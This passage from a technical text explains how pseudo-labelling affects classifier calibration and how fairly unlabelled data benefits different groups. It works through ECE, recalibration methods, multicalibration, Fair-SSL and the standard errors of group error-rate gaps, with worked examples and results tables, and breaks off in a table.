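|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 8.5 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 7.5 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The Brier score is 21.0 / 100 = 0.21. If the developers replace the three scores with 0.20, 0.55 and 0.70, the accuracy stays at 72 percent, the ECE falls to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.193. A model that gives all 100 patients a score of 0.42, the overall share of positives, also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.244 because a single score does not separate positive patients from negative ones.

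With more than two classes, researchers usually compare the highest class probability, called the model's confidence, with the share of predictions that are correct.

### Why pseudo-labels make a model overconfident

In the earlier FixMatch example, the pseudo-label turned a 97 percent probability of "cat" into certainty. If 3 percent of such pseudo-labels are wrong, a calibrated model should predict 97 percent, but the loss keeps pushing the probability towards 100.

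Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) analysed this effect in *Do not trust what you trust*. After some training, the model assigned both copies of an image to the same class for more than 80 percent of the unlabelled images in use. For these images, the loss is minus the logarithm of the model's own highest probability, so the loss reaches zero only when that probability is 1.

Older methods minimise the entropy of the predictions, which also rewards confidence but pushes less on uncertain cases than pseudo-labelling does. With two classes and a probability of 0.6, the slope of the entropy is about 0.4 and that of the pseudo-label loss is about 1.7, so the pseudo-label loss pushes about four times as hard on a prediction that is little better than a guess.

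Pseudo-labels can also distort class proportions. In the earlier example of a self-reinforcing mistake, 25 percent of cases were positive, but self-training ended up marking 50 percent as positive. If a model's scores average 50 percent on that data, its ECE must be at least 25 percentage points.

The effect is not universal. In *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (2021), pseudo-labels improved calibration in two of four tests and worsened it in the other two. *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-supervised Learning* (2022) reports that FixMatch settings with higher accuracy also tended to have lower ECE. If a model is overconfident throughout, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so raising accuracy without raising confidence lowers ECE.

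### How large the loss of calibration is

*CalibrateMix* (Rahman, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reports error and calibration on standard image datasets. The table compares FixMatch with supervised training on all the labels. Error rates are in percent and ECE is in percentage points. WebVision is a large collection of photographs from the web.

| Dataset | Labels for FixMatch | FixMatch error | FixMatch ECE | Supervised error | Supervised ECE |
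|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 4.3 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 44.5 | 35.9 | 19.4 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 29.9 | 21.2 | 19.4 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 22.9 | 15.7 | 19.4 | 6.8 |
| ImageNet | 10% | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.1 | 6.6 |
| WebVision | 10% | 44.5 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 7.6 |

With 10,000 labels on CIFAR-100, FixMatch's error rate was only 3.5 percentage points higher than the supervised network's, but its ECE was more than twice as high. If FixMatch was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 91 percent with 400 labels, 91 percent with 2,500 and 93 percent with 10,000. Its accuracy rose from 56 to 77 percent as labels were added. One could therefore tell almost nothing from the model's confidence about how few labels it had learned from.

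The ImageNet figures may overstate the problem for better models. This FixMatch network was 56.5 percent accurate, below the 68.5 percent that Weng and colleagues reached with the same labelled fraction. Pretraining also seems to improve calibration. With 400 labels on CIFAR-100, Mishra and colleagues measured an ECE of 13.5 points for FixMatch on a pretrained vision transformer, compared with 35.9 for the network trained from scratch.

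Supervised networks trained on few labels can be even more overconfident. On STL-10, a supervised network trained on all 5,000 labelled images had an ECE of 24.1 points. FixMatch with 1,000 labels and the unlabelled images had an ECE of 4.2 points, although the copied test images in that dataset may have made this figure artificially low.

Developers can reduce overconfidence during training without extra labels. Mishra and colleagues penalised the model when its raw score for its chosen class exceeded the others by more than a set margin. With 200 labels on CIFAR-100, this lowered FixMatch's ECE from 27.8 to 21.6 points. Rahman and colleagues trained on blends of labelled and pseudo-labelled images, pairing easy images with hard ones. FixMatch's ECE with 2,500 labels on CIFAR-100 fell from 21.2 to 12.7 points.

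However, softening the training targets by a fixed amount can make calibration worse. Label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100 percent with a slightly lower one, reduced SoftMatch's ECE on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels from 15.3 to 6.1 points. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, it raised the ECE from 2.2 to 7.0 points, presumably by making an accurate model underconfident. Developers need trusted labels to find out whether smoothing has helped or hurt.

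### Repairing the scores with trusted labels

Recalibration fits a function that converts a trained model's scores into better-calibrated probabilities, without changing the model. Like tuning and auditing, it needs labelled examples from outside the training set.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of the score, ln(s / (1 − s)), by a single parameter, T, and converts the result back to a probability. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.60 becomes 0.55. A score of 0.5 does not change, so no decision changes in a two-class task with a threshold of 0.5. One parameter may not be enough. In the table of 100 patients, turning 0.1 into 0.20 requires T = 1.6, but turning 0.9 into 0.70 requires T = 2.6.

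Beta calibration has three parameters. Ji and colleagues give its formula as

f(s; a, b, c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c − a ln s + b ln(1 − s)))

where a and b are at least zero. If a = b = 1 and c = 0, the scores do not change. If a = b and c = 0, the method is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. Unequal values of a and b let it treat high and low scores differently, and c shifts all the log-odds up or down. The shift can correct distorted class proportions. Suppose a model behaves as if half the cases were positive when only a quarter are, and this has multiplied all its odds by three. Setting c = −ln 3 turns a score of 0.5 into 0.25 and a score of 0.9 into 0.75. Platt scaling, a common two-parameter method, corresponds to a = b with a free c when it works on log-odds.

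Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of positives in its bin, so ten bins require ten separate estimates. Isotonic regression fits its steps to the data and requires only that the result never falls as the score rises. Both can correct almost any pattern of errors, but they need more labels. With 80 labels in ten equal bins, each bin has 8, and an estimated share of 80 percent has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Reducing that error to 5 points takes 64 labels per bin, or 640 in total.

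*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) compares how many labels different methods need to reach a calibration error of ε. Methods with a few parameters need a number proportional to 1/ε², provided that some setting of those parameters is well calibrated. Histogram binning with B bins needs a number proportional to B/ε². The paper's own method, which fits a smooth curve and then averages the curve's values within each bin, needs about 1/ε² + B. With 100 bins on CIFAR-10, this method's calibration error was 35 percent lower than histogram binning's.

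*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, reports nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images in which smooth functions outperformed binning. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) warns that isotonic regression may overfit a small set. For a project with 80 spare labels, temperature or Platt scaling is therefore the safer choice.

### Why the ECE is too high when labels are few

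Even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive measured ECE, because the share of positives in each bin differs from the true probability by chance. The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so positive and negative errors add up instead of cancelling.

For example, suppose a perfectly calibrated model puts equal numbers of people in ten bins, with scores of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Its true ECE is zero, but its measured ECE will average about 10 points with 100 labels, 3 points with 1,000 and 1 point with 10,000.

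*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) simulated models with known calibration errors, using a measure related to ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. With fewer than 500 examples, the measure could reliably detect only errors above 10 percent, and detecting a 2 percent error took more than 10,000. The estimates were most biased for well-calibrated models. This fits the results in *The Confidence Trap* (2026), where a poorly calibrated language model's measured ECE fell only from 26.3 points with 50 examples to 24.0 with 500.

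Using fewer bins reduces the bias, but wide bins can hide real errors. If a model's scores are too high for half of a bin and too low for the other half, the bin looks calibrated. Kumar and colleagues found that 15 bins gave an error of about 2 points for one recalibrated ImageNet model, while using more bins revealed an error at least twice as large. They measured this with 25,000 labels, so chance had little effect on the result.

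Roelofs and colleagues recommend putting an equal number of examples in each bin. They also recommend either subtracting an estimate of the bias or using as many bins as possible while the share of positives still rises with the score. Another option is to compare models by their Brier scores, as Berta and colleagues do. The Brier score is a plain average and does not have this bias, but it varies from sample to sample and measures more than calibration.

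### Recalibrating with weak labels

Suppose the developers recalibrate with weak labels from a source that marks 90 percent of positives and 10 percent of negatives as positive. Among people whose true probability of being positive is 0.98, the source would mark 88 percent as positive. Recalibrating to these labels would lower a correct score of 0.98 to 0.88, and more labels from the same source would not correct the error.

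If the developers know the two error rates, they can reverse the effect by subtracting the false positive rate from the observed share and dividing by the difference between the true and false positive rates: (0.884 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.98. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, estimated the rates from how often several annotators agreed, much as the label models in the previous section do. They tested the correction on models for four tabular datasets about income, credit card default, mortgages and medical care. The models had learned from the original labels, and simulated annotators supplied the weak labels. The next table gives the ECE against the original labels, in percentage points.

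| Dataset | Before recalibration | Platt scaling, weak labels as they are | Platt scaling, corrected weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6 | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| CreditDefault | 8.4 | 10.1 | 2.4 |
| HMDA | 6.4 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| MEPS | 10.7 | 11.8 | 3.4 |

Recalibrating with uncorrected weak labels made calibration worse on every dataset. The simulated annotators made independent errors at fixed rates, as the method assumes. Real annotators make more mistakes on hard cases, so Hanada and Futami also tried real crowd labels for CIFAR-10, reduced to two classes, animals and vehicles. Recalibrating without correction lowered the ECE against the average crowd label from 2.8 to 0.5 points, so a developer who had only the crowd labels would have seen an improvement, but it raised the ECE against the original labels. Recalibrating with correction lowered the ECE against the original labels.

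### Calibration within groups

In the first section's example, a score of 0.7 was correct for the 200 people overall, but too low for the majority and too high for the 40 minority members, of whom only half were positive. None of the methods above can fix this if the developers fit one function for everyone, because two people with the same score will get the same new score.

Fitting a separate function for each group solves that problem but leaves fewer labels for each fit. Ji and colleagues fit a beta curve for each group and assume that the groups' parameters come from a shared distribution, so the curve for a group with few labels is estimated partly from information about the other groups.

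Comparing the groups' ECEs can also mislead. In the running example, 2,000 random labels cover 1,600 majority and 400 minority members. If the model were perfectly calibrated for both groups and each group's scores were spread evenly over ten bins, the measured ECE would average about 2.5 points for the majority and 5 for the minority. The model's probabilities would look worse for the minority only because that group had fewer labels.

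Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within many groups at once, including overlapping ones. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, define the error as

MC(f) = max |E[c(X) · w(f(X)) · (Y − f(X))]|

where f(X) is the score, Y is the true class, c selects a group and w selects a range of scores. The maximum is over all the chosen groups and ranges. Suppose the 200 people belong to a population of 1,000. The 40 minority members have 20 positives, but their scores add up to 28, so their term is (20 − 28) / 1,000 = −0.008. The term is small because the group is small, although its scores are 20 points too high. A tolerance of 0.01 would accept this model.

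Futami and Ishida showed how to estimate these terms without ordinary labelled data, in three settings:

- Positive-unlabelled data consists of some known positives and a random unlabelled sample. If 400 of the 1,000 people are positive, the 20 minority positives with a score of 0.7 are 5 percent of all positives. The unlabelled sample shows that 4 percent of the population are minority members with that score. The term is therefore 0.4 × 0.05 − 0.04 × 0.7 = −0.008, as before.
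- Unlabelled-unlabelled data consists of two unlabelled sets with different, known shares of positives, as in the example of the two clinics.
- Positive-confidence data consists only of positives, each with its probability of being positive. A positive with a probability of 0.25 stands for four similar people, three of them negative.

The correction algorithm finds a group and score range whose estimated term is too large, shifts those scores slightly to reduce it, and repeats until no such term remains. The number of examples that guarantees success grows only logarithmically with the number of groups and ranges. But it is proportional to 1/ε⁴, where ε is the tolerance, so halving the tolerance multiplies that number by 16.

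Futami and Ishida tested the method on the same four tables with six kinds of model. Estimates from positive-unlabelled and unlabelled-unlabelled data were mostly close to those from true labels, but estimates from positive-confidence data were sometimes far off, probably because another model supplied the probabilities. Models trained on weak data were less well calibrated than models trained on true labels, and correction helped them more. On photographs of faces and online comments, correction with weak data also reduced both the ECE and the multicalibration error without a large loss of accuracy. However, those results show the best of three methods for each measure, and Platt scaling was often as good as the new algorithm. Futami and Ishida also set aside 40 percent of the data for correction in the experiments on tables.

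The method handles only two classes, and it needs the share of positives in the population. Lu and colleagues found that training can tolerate moderate errors in such shares. Calibration is more sensitive to them. If the developers in the example believed that 45 percent of people were positive when the true share was 40 percent, they would estimate that 79 percent of people with a score of 0.7 were positive, and would raise scores that were already correct on average. Errors of this size would be common with a random sample of 100 trusted labels, which estimates a share of 40 percent with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

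## Why some groups gain less from unlabelled data

A method that raises average accuracy can still leave some groups no better off, or worse off. In *The Rich Get Richer*, Zhu and colleagues argue that semi-supervised learning tends to do this. A model trained on few labels classifies some groups more accurately than others. Its pseudo-labels are more often right for the groups it already classifies well, so training on them helps those groups most. For groups the model often misclassifies, the pseudo-labels mainly reinforce its mistakes.

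The argument applies to classes as well as to groups defined by sex or race. Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 with MixMatch, which makes each pseudo-label by averaging the model's predictions for several altered copies of an image. With 25 labels per class, accuracy on cars started high and kept improving, while accuracy on dogs stayed low. When half the classes had only 12 labels each, accuracy on dogs fell during training.

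### An upper limit on each group's error

Zhu and colleagues support the argument with a theorem about a simple form of self-training. The developers train a first model on the labelled examples, use it to label all the unlabelled ones, and train a second model on everything. For any group, with probability at least 1 − δ, the second model's error rate is at most

η + s + √(2 ln(4/δ) / N)

where N is the number of examples from the group, labelled and unlabelled.

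- η is the expected share of wrong labels in the group's training data. It equals the first model's error rate times the unlabelled share, so an error rate of 25 percent with 90 percent of the examples unlabelled gives 22.5 percent.
- s measures how undecided the pseudo-labels are. A pseudo-label of 70 percent "dog" and 30 percent "cat" contributes 0.3. FixMatch keeps only the most likely class, which makes s zero.
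- The last term allows for chance and shrinks as N grows. It assumes that the N examples are independent, which is only plausible if the augmentations are good.

The limit for the first model has the same last term, but with the number of labelled examples in place of N. It also has a term for cases that even the best classifier would get wrong. Zhu and colleagues assume that this term equals s, so the two cancel in the comparison.

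The table sets both to zero and applies the limits to a group with 1,000 examples, 100 of them labelled, with δ = 0.05.

| First model's error rate | Wrong labels (η) | Limit for the first model | Limit for the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 29.6% | 13.9% |
| 15% | 13.5% | 29.6% | 22.9% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 29.6% | 31.9% |

The unlabelled examples reduce the chance term by about 20 percentage points for every group, but each group's wrong pseudo-labels add error. The limit rises for a group if the first model's error rate on that group is above about 22.5 percent.

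The table compares upper limits, which can be far from the actual errors, so it does not prove that such a group will do worse. In the first row, the limit falls from 30 to 14 percent, although the first model's error rate was only 5 percent.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower limit, which shows that a second model that closely reproduces the pseudo-labels will reproduce most of their mistakes. But they assume that the second model is equally likely to follow right and wrong pseudo-labels. Semi-supervised learning works when the second model rejects wrong pseudo-labels more often than right ones. If it copied every pseudo-label, it would make the same mistakes as the first model, and no group would gain or lose.

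The theorem also doesn't account for how flexible the model is. The proof takes an inequality that holds for a classifier chosen before anyone sees the data and applies it to one fitted to that data. A model flexible enough to memorise its training examples could have no training errors and still do badly on new cases. Zhu and colleagues say that standard methods can extend the analysis to restricted sets of classifiers, but this would add a term to the limit, and the term could be large for a neural network.

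Finally, real methods relabel the examples many times. Zhu and colleagues describe their two-step version as a worst case because repeated relabelling may correct mistakes, but it can also multiply them, as the earlier number-line examples showed. The theorem is best read as a formal statement of the intuition, and the evidence for unequal benefits has to come from experiments.

### The benefit ratio

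To compare groups, Zhu and colleagues define the benefit ratio:

benefit ratio = (a_semi − a_base) / (a_full − a_base)

Here a_base is the group's accuracy after training on only the few labelled examples, a_semi is its accuracy after semi-supervised training, and a_full is its accuracy after supervised training with every example labelled. The ratio is the share of the possible improvement gained by using the unlabelled data.

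Suppose a model trained on few labels is right for 80 percent of the majority and 60 percent of the minority, and full labelling would raise these figures to 90 and 85 percent. If semi-supervised training reaches 88 and 62 percent, the benefit ratio is 8/10 = 0.80 for the majority and 2/25 = 0.08 for the minority. If the minority's accuracy instead falls to 55 percent, its ratio is −5/25 = −0.20.

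Zhu and colleagues propose that a fair method should give every group the same ratio. The groups would still differ in accuracy, since with a ratio of 0.80 for both, the majority would reach 88 percent and the minority 80. The ratio also becomes unstable when full labelling would change accuracy very little, because the denominator is close to zero. Developers with few labels cannot compute the ratio because they do not know a_full, which Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating from other knowledge about the task.

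### Experiments with images and comments

On CIFAR-10 and on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic, classes that started with higher accuracy generally had higher benefit ratios, and some of the weakest classes had ratios near zero. In a harsher test on CIFAR-10, five of the ten classes had 20 labels each and the other five had 10, and the unlabelled images were split in the same proportion. Accuracy fell for two classes with MixMatch and for four with UDA, another consistency method.

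Some classes improved even though they started with less than 30 percent accuracy. Losses were less common when there were more labels or the data was balanced.

Groups can also gain different amounts when the labels do not identify them. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 broader ones, such as fish and flowers. Zhu and colleagues trained models to predict only the broad class, then measured accuracy for each of the 100 narrow classes. Some narrow classes had negative benefit ratios even though all were equally common. The table shows how the results changed with the number of labels. All figures except the number of labels are in percent or percentage points, and the standard deviations are across the narrow classes.

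| Labels | Average accuracy | Standard deviation of accuracy | Average benefit ratio | Standard deviation of benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52.9 | 32.4 | 48.9 | 33.4 |
| 1,000 | 60.9 | 28.6 | 54.0 | 28.6 |
| 2,000 | 68.0 | 23.5 | 56.4 | 22.1 |
| 4,000 | 74.7 | 16.8 | 66.2 | 16.9 |

The last row corresponds to about 9 percent of the 45,000 training images. Even there, accuracy differed widely between the narrow classes.

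The Jigsaw experiments come closest to a fairness problem. Jigsaw is a collection of online comments, each labelled as toxic or not and marked with the groups of people it mentions. The experiments therefore group comments by whom they mention, not by who wrote them. The next table gives the benefit ratios in percent. "Balanced" means that Zhu and colleagues reweighted the comments so that all eight groups counted equally.

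| Comments that mention | 400 labels, unbalanced | 400 labels, labelled data balanced | 400 labels, all data balanced | 800 labels, all data balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people, toxic | 24.7 | 28.2 | 28.6 | 13.0 |
| Black people, toxic | 21.8 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Latin people, toxic | 28.2 | 25.2 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| White people, toxic | −9.6 | 33.9 | 40.6 | 24.0 |
| Asian people, not toxic | 27.3 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 3.9 |
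| Black people, not toxic | −8.3 | −11.3 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Latin people, not toxic | −13.8 | −10.4 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| White people, not toxic | 29.5 | 3.7 | −7.4 | 20.0 |
| Standard deviation | 19.28 | 17.29 | 15.29 | 7.64 |

With 400 unbalanced labels, three of the eight groups lost accuracy. One of them was the largest group, toxic comments that mention white people, so large groups can lose accuracy too. In the two groups of harmless comments with negative ratios, unlabelled data made the model more likely to classify the comments as toxic.

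Adding labels reduced the standard deviation more than balancing did. Balancing all the data lowered it from 19.28 to 15.29, and adding labels lowered it to 7.64. It is unclear how many labels were added, because an appendix lists 7.64 under 1,200 labels and 11.69 under 800. In a real project, developers could not balance the unlabelled comments without already knowing which were toxic, and Zhu and colleagues call this setting "not practical".

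The ratios for single groups are noisy. If the test set was a tenth of the balanced collection, each group had about 142 test comments, and an accuracy of 70 percent would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. A loss of only 2 points where full labelling would have added 27 would give a ratio of −7.4 percent. The unlabelled comments also contributed little overall, with an average ratio between 12 and 15 percent in all four settings.

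### Fair-SSL and its ten percent

Chakraborty and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They reported that Fair-SSL, with a tenth of the training labels, reduces bias about as well as methods that use all of them. It has three steps:

1. Choose a small starting set of rows with trustworthy labels. The set contains equal numbers from four cells, which for German Credit are men and women with good and bad credit.
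2. Give pseudo-labels to the remaining rows by self-training, label propagation or one of two related methods. Label spreading resembles label propagation but can also revise the original labels. Co-training fits a separate model to each feature and takes a majority vote.
3. Add artificial rows, made by combining similar real ones, until all four cells are equally large. Then train an ordinary classifier on the result.

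The researchers tested Fair-SSL on ten datasets with three kinds of classifier. They compared it 324 times with each of three supervised methods, on accuracy, error rates and group gaps. Against Fair-SMOTE, the supervised method that supplied the third step, Fair-SSL did better in 19 comparisons, worse in 30 and tied in 275. A tie means that a statistical test found no clear difference, which doesn't show that the methods are equally good.

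The drawback is visible in Adult, a census dataset used to predict who has a high income. The table compares Fair-SSL with plain logistic regression and Fair-SMOTE.

| Method | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Gap in true positive rate between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all labels | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Fair-SMOTE, all labels | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
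| Fair-SSL, self-training | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Fair-SSL, label propagation | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Fair-SSL, label spreading | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Fair-SSL, co-training | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

Fair-SSL almost closed the gap, but its false positive rate was four to six times that of logistic regression. About three quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would have no gap and would be more accurate than any version of Fair-SSL. A small gap therefore means little without the error rates. Much of the loss of accuracy comes from the balancing step, since Fair-SMOTE also lost 10 percentage points with all the labels. Having fewer labels and using pseudo-labels account for at most another 2 to 11 points.

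Chakraborty and colleagues also varied the size of the starting set. The gap is again the difference in true positive rate between the sexes. COMPAS records whether criminal defendants in Florida reoffended, and Student Performance contains school grades.

| Dataset | Measure | Logistic regression, all labels | Fair-SSL, 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
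| Adult | Gap | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| COMPAS | Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| COMPAS | Gap | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Student Performance | Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Student Performance | Gap | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The Fair-SSL paper concludes that its method reduces bias even with very few labels. That holds for Adult and COMPAS, but on Student Performance, Fair-SSL's gap was larger than logistic regression's with 1 and 5 percent of the labels. Student Performance has only 1,044 rows, so 1 percent of the training data is about 8 students, or two for each combination of group and outcome, compared with almost 400 people in Adult.

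The bigger problem is that the label count leaves out the labels used to screen the training rows and to choose between the four versions. On Adult, the screening used the labels of about 39,000 people to select fewer than 4,000, and choosing a version used the labels of about 7,800. Even without the screening, training and choosing a version would therefore use between 20 and 30 percent of the training labels.

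The screening probably also improves the results. It keeps the rows that simple models classify correctly, so the starting set consists of clear cases. Starting with clear cases also helped FixMatch.

Filling the four cells equally requires extra labelling. A starting set of 80 customers from German Credit would need 20 from each combination of sex and credit risk. If 30 percent of both men and women are bad risks, the bank would have to label about 67 men and 67 women to find 20 bad risks of each sex, for a total of about 134 labels instead of 80.

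The experiments also don't show how much the unlabelled rows contributed, because no comparison model was trained on the small starting set alone with the same balancing step. The whole procedure can produce small gaps on these datasets, but the pseudo-labels may not be the reason.

In *Fair Semi-supervised Representation Learning for Tabular Data Classification* (2023), Yang, Cerrato and colleagues tested their own version of Fair-SSL and three other methods with 100 to 2,000 labels for training and 100 for tuning. All four methods became more accurate but less fair with more labels, whereas in Chakraborty and colleagues' tests more labels generally narrowed the gaps.

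The difference may lie in the measure, since Yang and colleagues compared the share of each group that the model marks positive. A model that has learned almost nothing marks people nearly at random, so these shares are similar. As it learns, it picks up any difference between the groups in how often their labels are positive. A model can therefore become less fair by this measure while its error rates become more equal across groups.

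### Biased labels and the cost of fairness

Chakraborty and colleagues believed that about a tenth of the recorded labels in their datasets were unfair, and they removed suspicious rows from the starting set. But they assumed that the recorded test labels were unbiased and measured accuracy against them. If the test labels are unfair too, a fairer model will seem less accurate than it is.

In 2019, Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea with simulated data, where they knew both the true labels and the biased ones. They trained a classifier on biased labels and used unlabelled data to make it fairer. Its loss was the ordinary loss on the labelled examples plus a weight times

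(p̄₁ − p̄₂)²

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average predicted probabilities for the two groups in the unlabelled data. If the averages are 0.30 and 0.40, the penalty is 0.01. The developers need to know each unlabelled person's group, but not their class.

The fairer classifiers were more accurate than those from ordinary supervised training when measured against the true labels, and the difference grew as the researchers increased the bias in the labels. Measuring against the biased labels sometimes made the fairer classifiers look less accurate.

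The unlabelled data mattered most when the labelled sample was unrepresentative. In one experiment, Wick and colleagues made positives in the protected group rarer in the training set than in the population. A model trained in the ordinary way learned this false pattern and was unfair to the protected group. Two methods that enforced fairness on the training set overcorrected and were unfair to the other group. The semi-supervised method treated the two groups almost equally, because its unlabelled data represented the population.

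These results depend on the assumption that positives are truly equally common in both groups. On COMPAS data, where this was false, the penalty at first reduced accuracy and helped only after the researchers made the labels heavily biased. If a disease is twice as common in one group, the penalty would push the model towards missing cases in that group or raising false alarms in the other. Developers cannot check the assumption using only the biased labels.

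### When few people have a recorded group

Many projects have class labels for every training example but group labels for only a few, perhaps because privacy law limits what they may record. Most fair training methods penalise differences between groups, so they need a group label for each example.

Jung, Chun and Moon studied this problem in *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels*, using a collection of face photographs called UTKFace. They trained classifiers to sort people into three age classes and measured fairness across four ethnic groups. When only 10 percent of the images had a group label, training for fairness on those images alone gave less fair results than ordinary training on all the images.

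CGL trains a second classifier to predict the group. If the prediction is confident, the image gets that group as a pseudo-label. Otherwise it gets a random group, drawn in proportion to how common each group is in the image's age class. This is better than treating an uncertain guess as fact during fair training. The random labels cancel out on average, so those images have in effect no influence on the fairness penalty, but the model can still learn age from them.

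With 10 percent of the group labels, adding CGL to one fair training method raised accuracy by 8.23 percentage points over using the group-labelled images alone. It also reduced the largest accuracy gap between ethnic groups within an age class by 8.75 points.

More class labels can help as much as fair training. Fair training on the original images, with all the group labels, reduced the gap from 39 to 25 points. Ordinary training with 73,377 extra images, which had age labels but no group labels, reduced it to 24. Jung and colleagues report that combining the extra images with fair training and CGL reduced it to 19.5.

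*FairNet* (Zhou, Liu and Jiang, 2025) needed even fewer group labels. A detector tries to identify members of the weaker group, and the model applies a small correction only to the cases it flags. The correction makes the model's representation of these cases more like its representation of the other group's cases in the same class. The researchers tested the system on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The model predicted whether the person was male, and the groups were people with and without blond hair. The table gives percentages and percentage points. The error-rate gap is the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

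| Images with a group label | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for the worse group | Error-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 95.7 | 77.7 | 10.2 |
| 163 (0.1%) | 95.7 | 81.9 | 7.3 |
| 1,627 (1%) | 95.7 | 84.7 | 6.5 |
| 16,269 (10%) | 95.8 | 85.5 | 6.4 |
| 162,688 (all) | 95.9 | 86.0 | 5.9 |

The first 163 group labels produced about half of the total improvement for the worse group. However, a version that uses no group labels and flags unusual images instead also reached 81.9 percent. Group labels therefore gave an advantage only in larger numbers, and increasing them beyond 1 percent added little.

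The detector matters because the correction can harm people who do not need it. When Zhou and colleagues applied the correction to every image, the worse group's accuracy rose to 87.1 percent but overall accuracy fell to 94.1 percent. The evidence is narrow because hair colour is a stand-in for a protected group. Every training image also had a class label, so a project that lacks both group and class labels has a harder problem.

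In *Fairness Without Labels*, Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) began with a model that classified faces as male or female. On a test set of mostly East Asian faces, it was right for 98 percent of men but only 49 percent of women. They trained it further with FixMatch on FairFace, a racially balanced collection of faces, without using any of the collection's labels. Their change to FixMatch, called pseudo-balancing, keeps equal numbers of images with male and female pseudo-labels in each round.

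| Training with a confidence threshold of 0.9 | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97.9% | 48.6% | 73.3% |
| FixMatch | 97.4% | 54.1% | 75.7% |
| FixMatch with pseudo-balancing | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Fine-tuning on FairFace's true labels | 95.4% | 79.7% | 87.5% |

The women's benefit ratio was 0.18 without balancing and 0.92 with it. The ratio is misleading for men, because true labels lowered their accuracy by 2.6 points and pseudo-balancing lowered it by 15.6. Dividing the second loss by the first gives a benefit ratio of 6.

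Pseudo-balancing also depends on what the unlabelled images contain. When Dong and colleagues used only photographs of East Asian women, plain FixMatch raised accuracy for women to 74.6 percent, but pseudo-balancing lowered it to 44.1 percent, below the original model. Pseudo-balancing requires half of the pseudo-labels to be male, and in a collection without men, all of those are wrong. Even on a version of FairFace with equal numbers of men and women, pseudo-balancing with FlexMatch left accuracy for women at 40 percent.

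## How uncertain group error rates are when labels are few

Most of the studies described so far measured gaps between groups on fully labelled test sets. A project with few labels has to estimate each gap from a small sample, so the estimate may be far from the true value.

### The standard error of a gap

Only real positives count towards a true positive rate. The classifier finds each of them with some probability p, so a labelled positive is like one toss of a biased coin. The variance of one toss is p(1 − p), and the variance of the share found among n positives is p(1 − p)/n. For two independent groups the variances add up, and the square root of the sum is the standard error of the gap:

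SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of labelled positives in the two groups. About 95 percent of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap.

In the running example, 2,000 random labels include on average 320 majority positives and 80 minority positives. The classifier finds 95 percent of the majority positives and 90 percent of the minority positives. The variances of these two estimated rates are 0.00015 and 0.00113, so the standard error of the gap between them is 3.6 percentage points. This gives a 95 percent interval of ±7.0 points around a true gap of 5 points.

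The minority contributes 88 percent of the variance. Unlimited labels for the majority would narrow the interval only to ±6.6 points, whereas four times as many labelled minority positives would narrow it to ±4.1. The audit's precision therefore depends mainly on how many minority positives are labelled.

The next table shows the formula's results for random samples of different sizes. A gap is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level if its 95 percent interval excludes zero.

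| Labels in the audit | Minority positives among them | 95% interval (points) | Chance that the gap appears reversed | Chance of a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 16 | ±15.6 | 25% | 10% |
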